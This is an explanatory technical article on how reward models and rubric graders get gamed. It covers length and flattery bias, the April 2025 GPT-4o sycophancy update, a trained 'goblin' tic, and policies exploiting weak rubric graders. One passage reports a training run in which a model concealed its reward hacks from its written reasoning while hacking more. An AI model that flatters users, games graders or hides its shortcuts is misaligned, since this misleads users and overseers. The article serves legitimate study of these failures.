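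Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for each relevant fact and an unjustified 0.1 for every hundred words. If typical answers contain one more relevant fact for every extra hundred words, the score rises by 0.4 per hundred words on average. A developer who sees only scores and lengths will subtract the full 0.4 to correct for length. The table shows how three additions to an answer change its score after this correction.

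| Addition | Original score | After subtracting 0.4 | After subtracting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words of padding | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 100 words with one fact | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 200 words explaining one fact | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The full correction makes a careful explanation score no better than padding. It still rewards answers that contain more facts than usual for their length, so the policy would learn to be terse. The same objection applies to any method that reduces the score's correlation with length to zero, including ODIN and the verbosity correction in ArmoRM. Subtracting only 0.1 would be right, but the developer needs pairs of answers that differ in length and contain the same information to find that number.

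Leaving some of the bias in place is also risky. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies to solve mathematics problems using a length-biased score, corrected at four different strengths. When the policy was rewarded directly with the corrected score, its answers grew longer or shorter, depending on which the remaining bias favoured. The paper describes such a bias as harmless when the score is only read, but unsafe when a policy is optimized against it.

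### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison pairs that come close to this ideal. It tests five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original would also have measured the side effects of rewriting.

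For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They then scored the pairs with four reward models fitted to the same Skywork preference data. They measured skew, which is how often a reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. They favoured vague answers, which make many broad claims and few specific ones, far more often than people did. They disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs testing lists, because people liked lists about as much as the reward models did.

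For flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. Reward models and people can choose flattery at similar rates and still disagree often. If each chooses the flattering answer half the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on half the pairs. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise, since each majority was based on only three votes.

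When used as graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version of a response roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language-model graders also gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety, so replacing human labellers with such a grader doesn't remove the problem.

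Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of such biases in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response used a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon is slight, equivalent to a weight of about 0.18 if nothing else differed. But when two responses differ only in jargon, any positive weight makes the reward model choose the one with jargon every time. We can therefore infer a weight's sign from high skew, but little about its size.

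*From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model can learn a strong preference for a format such as bold text or lists even when less than 1% of its training data is biased toward that format.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and retrained the models on the altered pairs. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while average scores on RewardBench barely changed. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Every added pair trained the reward model to prefer the response without the feature, even if the model hadn't previously overrated that feature. The researchers did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

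### Flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

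OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

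Adding user ratings to a reward model can make it reward flattery, even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal, which has a weight of 1, and 0.6 higher on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank reply's total reward is higher by 0.08. If they have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply's total is higher by 0.1, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

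OpenAI's automatic evaluations before the update looked good, but none of the ones that could have blocked a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

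Over the following weekend the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for holding back a release.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes only the ratings.

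### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", a habit that, unlike the known risks of length and flattery, nobody would have put on a list of features. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

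The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and not take itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

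The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was adding to it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That percentage shows how widespread the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

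OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions as in responses with them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a reward given under one condition can change its behaviour under others.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the habit more persistent, because its training examples included some responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. A rewarded response that mentioned a goblin could therefore become an example for the model to imitate, which produced more goblins in later rounds. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with both words. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

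OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention the listed creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the words but doesn't remove the trained habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature mentions.

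This cause, unlike those of the GPT-4o update, has several pieces of evidence behind it: the concentration in one personality, the comparison of scores on the same tasks, and the parallel rise during training. The audit worked because someone had already noticed the word. A tic of more common words, such as the "Okay" that opened most replies in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, would be harder to spot.

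### Penalties

A penalty is a negative weight, and the policy responds to it as it does to a positive one, by making whatever change most easily raises the score.

A common length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. One comparison method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* subtracts 0.001 per token, so 500 extra tokens lower the reward by half a point. The right amount depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. In experiments by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, a fixed penalty gave better answers at a given length than no penalty, but it helped less than removing length from the reward model.

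Singhal and colleagues based the size of their length penalty on the spread of recent scores. With this penalty, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the simulated judges preferred them to the unpenalised policy's answers only 44% of the time.

Training pressure can also make a policy stop mentioning its shortcuts while it keeps taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The results come from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

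## Checklists of weighted criteria and how they are gamed

Length, flattery and verbal tics can get into a reward without anyone choosing them. With a rubric, the developer chooses what earns reward by listing what a good answer to a specific prompt should contain. Each criterion is a feature, equal to 1 if a grader finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. The rubric's author, often another language model, usually picks the weights, whereas OpenAI's rule-based rewards and ArmoRM fit them to data.

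### How a rubric adds up

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weight of the criteria that a response meets by the total weight:

r(x,y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where cⱼ is the grader's verdict on criterion j. The division puts every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with a long list doesn't pay more than one with a short list. A mathematics problem with a checkable answer is the special case of a single criterion.

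The team had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer to each. The models labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A response earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table scores two invented answers using the team's weights. The long answer explains everything well but recommends 400 mEq, while the short one gives the reference dose and explains why it only partly corrects the acidosis.

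| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
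| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dose is what the patient will receive, yet getting it wrong lowers the long answer's score by only 0.19. The short answer would score higher only if the dose criterion had a weight above 2.7, nearly three times that of any other criterion.

The weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels from their rubrics, the resulting policy scored 38.8% on a medical test, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

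### What rubrics have gained

People can see which criteria a response met and rewrite any criteria they dislike. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) list this transparency and control among the main reasons for using rubrics.

There is also evidence that rubrics produce better policies. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. The grader always gave a single score from 1 to 10, but the researchers varied the information it was given.

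| What the grader consulted | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and turning the reference answer into a rubric worked best. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than lists written for each question. Rubrics also helped graders of every size pick the answer that practitioners had approved, and small graders improved most.

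HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't use rubrics, and policies trained on them still scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than policies trained on a plain mark.

None of these comparisons includes a reward model fitted to human preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison and favors checklists. Rubrics can also complement automatic tests. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than either method alone.

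In the first experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, policies trained to complete a checklist sometimes gamed it by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

Another weakness of the HealthBench results is that Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the policies during and after training. If a policy had learned to exploit that grader's mistakes, this would have appeared as improvement in the evaluation.

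### When the grader gives credit it shouldn't

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI).

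A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same criteria. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by giving credit where the panel did not.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If a policy earned ten equally weighted new credits and the whole panel rejected four, the share would be 40%.

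| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the panel rejected most of what the policy was newly rewarded for. In medicine, the rise was almost the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

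This measure would tend to rise even if exploitation didn't grow, because a grader that errs at random keeps giving some false credits, and these make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the policy trained with the weak grader also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near there.

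The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by the kind of mistake. The bicarbonate question can illustrate each kind:

- In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of a criterion, as if an answer said "150 mEq" without giving a time period.
- In 34.6%, it credited something the response had only implied, such as a reason for the partial correction that the answer never gave.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic, such as a general warning about side effects in place of the risk of overcorrection.

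The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better grader therefore makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* recommends that each criterion be objective and cover one thing, which would remove many of the chances to accept a partial answer.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

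Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. For each response they computed the average log-probability per token twice, once without the rubric in the instructions and once with it:

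gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the comparison answers after being shown the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like them.

Before training, the policy met criteria worth 0.75 of the total in medicine when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not, according to the panel. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy can already write about the relevant points when asked, so much of what it has to learn is which points an answer should cover.

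Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising until the end or very near it. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the training grader's peak lost 0.45–1.81%. The gap works as a stopping signal, but using it made little difference in these runs. Each configuration was trained only once.

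### When the grader is right and the answer still gets worse

Problems remained even with a strong grader. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy trained with the strong grader with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. In the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to penalise long lists with errors, which probably widened the gap.

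Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. About 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was on criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than the ways it might mislead or ramble.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the scores on individual criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with around 30 criteria each, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the result on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score that training tries to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the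 user.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of these criteria is that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long answer.

In a weighted sum, the credit for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. With equal weights, a reminder to drink water adds as much to the reward as a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance. The policy can learn to add the reminder almost immediately, so the early gains in reward come from easy criteria like this one.

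### Finding the incentive before training

The researchers confirmed this incentive without training a policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale. It also shows the effect of two alternative rewards that group the criteria, which are explained below.

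| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's key recommendation and adding the name of one relevant item could raise its score by about six points. A developer could check any rubric for this problem before paying for training.

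### Length, graders and the KL penalty

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests several other explanations for the fall by changing one thing at a time and keeping the weighted sum.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
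| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, though the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help either. A stronger KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the policy then gained less than two points of coverage.

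The researchers also changed the grader that evaluated the finished policies. GPT-5.6-luna ranked them in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 93.6% of the decided comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 65.7%.

The size of the fall depended on the grader, however. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the model that graded the training, recorded a drop of only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The share of physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. Grader error therefore seems to have contributed as well, but how much is unknown because no run used a stronger grader during training.

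Missing criteria also account for part of the damage. When the researchers added to every list a criterion that the answer should stay on the question and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the same weighted sum. They don't count this as a solution because the criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check. Even so, adding it raised appropriateness almost as much as grouping the original criteria did, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

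### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the list into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 when a response complies with criterion i, the credit for group k and the total reward are

sₖ = product of all qᵢ in group k

R = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

where Wₖ is the sum of the weights in the group, ignoring their signs. If compliance with each criterion is independent, raising the probability of meeting one of them is worth the group's share of the total weight times the probability that the response meets the rest of the group. In a group of three where each of the other two criteria holds 20% of the time, meeting the third earns only 4% of the group's weight on average. If the other two hold 90% of the time, it earns 81%. Scattered easy points become nearly worthless,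 and completing a group becomes valuable.

In the bicarbonate example, suppose one group contains the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the risk of overcorrection, with a total weight of 2.6. The other four criteria form a second group with a weight of 2.7. The long answer with the wrong dose completes only the second group and scores 0.51. The short answer completes only the first and scores 0.49. Grouping reduces the gap from 0.32 to 0.02, but the wrong answer still wins because the groups are added together.

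The choice of groups matters too. If the formula belonged with the dose, the short answer would complete neither group and score zero.

ProRubric has a language model group the criteria before training. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the whole group fails. It turned 32 criteria for answering a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer doesn't direct the user to urgent medical evaluation.

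| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. ProRubric's policy still scored only 36.8, 17 points below the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long. Two graders without a rubric disagreed about whether it was better than the untrained model. Adding a mild KL penalty closed much of the remaining gap and left coverage higher than the untrained model's. A KL penalty had not achieved both with the weighted sum.

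The edits in the earlier table suggest one reason for the shortfall. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, presumably because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and could lose no more points there.

Grouping also makes the grader's task harder. In ProRubric, the grader gives one verdict on a whole group of criteria, and the most common mistake in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues was accepting a response that met only part of a compound requirement. The grader could avoid this by judging each criterion separately and leaving a program to multiply the verdicts, but the researchers did not test that version.

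A simpler use of the same rubrics did better in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned the model on existing answers, choosing the one with the highest rubric score from each set of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage matched ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six optimizes for the rubric score far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, though some of the benefit may have come from whichever model wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while the score of ProRubric's policy stayed level.

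### Subjects in which quality held up

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The last two columns show the share of decided comparisons in which a grader without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum.

| Subject | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
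|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved by every measure, even with the weighted sum. In dialogue, the score fell a little, but both graders preferred the trained policy. In science, the graders disagreed almost completely. The trained policy's science answers were more complete and less focused, so whether they got worse depends on how much a reader values completeness.

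In medicine, mentioning an item without discussing it raised the score 32% as much as adding real substance did. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and there was no detectable effect in science or writing. This fits the severity of the fall in medicine, but the researchers could not explain why writing improved. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the differences between subjects may partly reflect differences between rubrics.

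### One mark for the whole list

Asking the grader to read the whole list and give a single mark matched ProRubric in medicine without regrouping the criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 47.6 for appropriateness, against 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results with a single mark, and found fixed weighted sums more brittle.

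The method worked less well in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The method also loses much of the transparency that made rubrics attractive, because nobody can see how the grader weighed a dosing error against a clear explanation.

### Transforming the scores before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the addition but change what goes into it. They worked with two neural reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each quality they chose a reference score for the prompt, which marks a response as good enough, and then added

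log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − rʳᵉᶠ) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. If the judgements of the two qualities are independent, the probability that the response passes on both is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is this sum.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the original scores gives both responses about 4.4 points, so training on the sum favors neither. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training on the transformed reward multiplies the first response's likelihood relative to the second by 1.8.

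The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by about 10 with the original score, but by only 1.01 after the transformation.

In the experiments, this sum beat the best of nine ordinary weightings in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, with a larger share of responses beating the starting policy's median on both qualities. Training on each transformed score separately also led to fewer lists and fewer stock suggestions to see a professional. Both changes to the score were necessary. Without a reference for each prompt, the transformation made results worse because preference data don't determine the zero point of the scores.

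Wang and colleagues used small models and did not test rubrics. Applying the formula to yes/no verdicts would only change each criterion's weight, because a verdict has just two possible values. A developer would need to use the grader's probability of a yes, so that a confident failure on one criterion would lower the total sharply.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of every rubric at each training step and computes the usual weighted sum from the remaining criteria. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, because training compares them with one another. A policy that has learned a trick for satisfying "well organised" therefore gets no reward for it on steps where that criterion has been removed.

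On average, dropout doesn't change which responses earn more. For independent removal with probability f, the expected lead of a response over its group, before rescaling, shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which later rescaling cancels. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × [(w₁δ₁)² + (w₂δ₂)² + …]

where δᵢ is the response's verdict on criterion i minus the group's average. A lead of 1 point from a single criterion has ten times the variance of a lead built from ten criteria at 0.1 each. Narrow advantages therefore give a less reliable signal, which may slow the learning of tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

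They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the policies on unfamiliar benchmarks. The table gives the policies' average scores over steps 400 to 600, late in training. The last column is the highest score the policy without dropout reached at any point.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
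|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs and often raised it by several points. When the team tried other rates on the medical task with the largest policy, a 60% dropout rate did slightly worse than no dropout. Another recent proposal, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0 against 28.2.

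Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the scores further for every policy size and both subjects.

Both graders in this study applied the same rubrics, so the results mostly concern credit that the training grader gave by mistake. They don't show whether dropout prevents padding that a correct grader would also reward. The study ran each condition only once, and every late score in the table is below the peak that the same policy reached without dropout. Stopping at that peak would have worked better, but finding it requires regular checks by a grader that cost at least 20 times as much per token.
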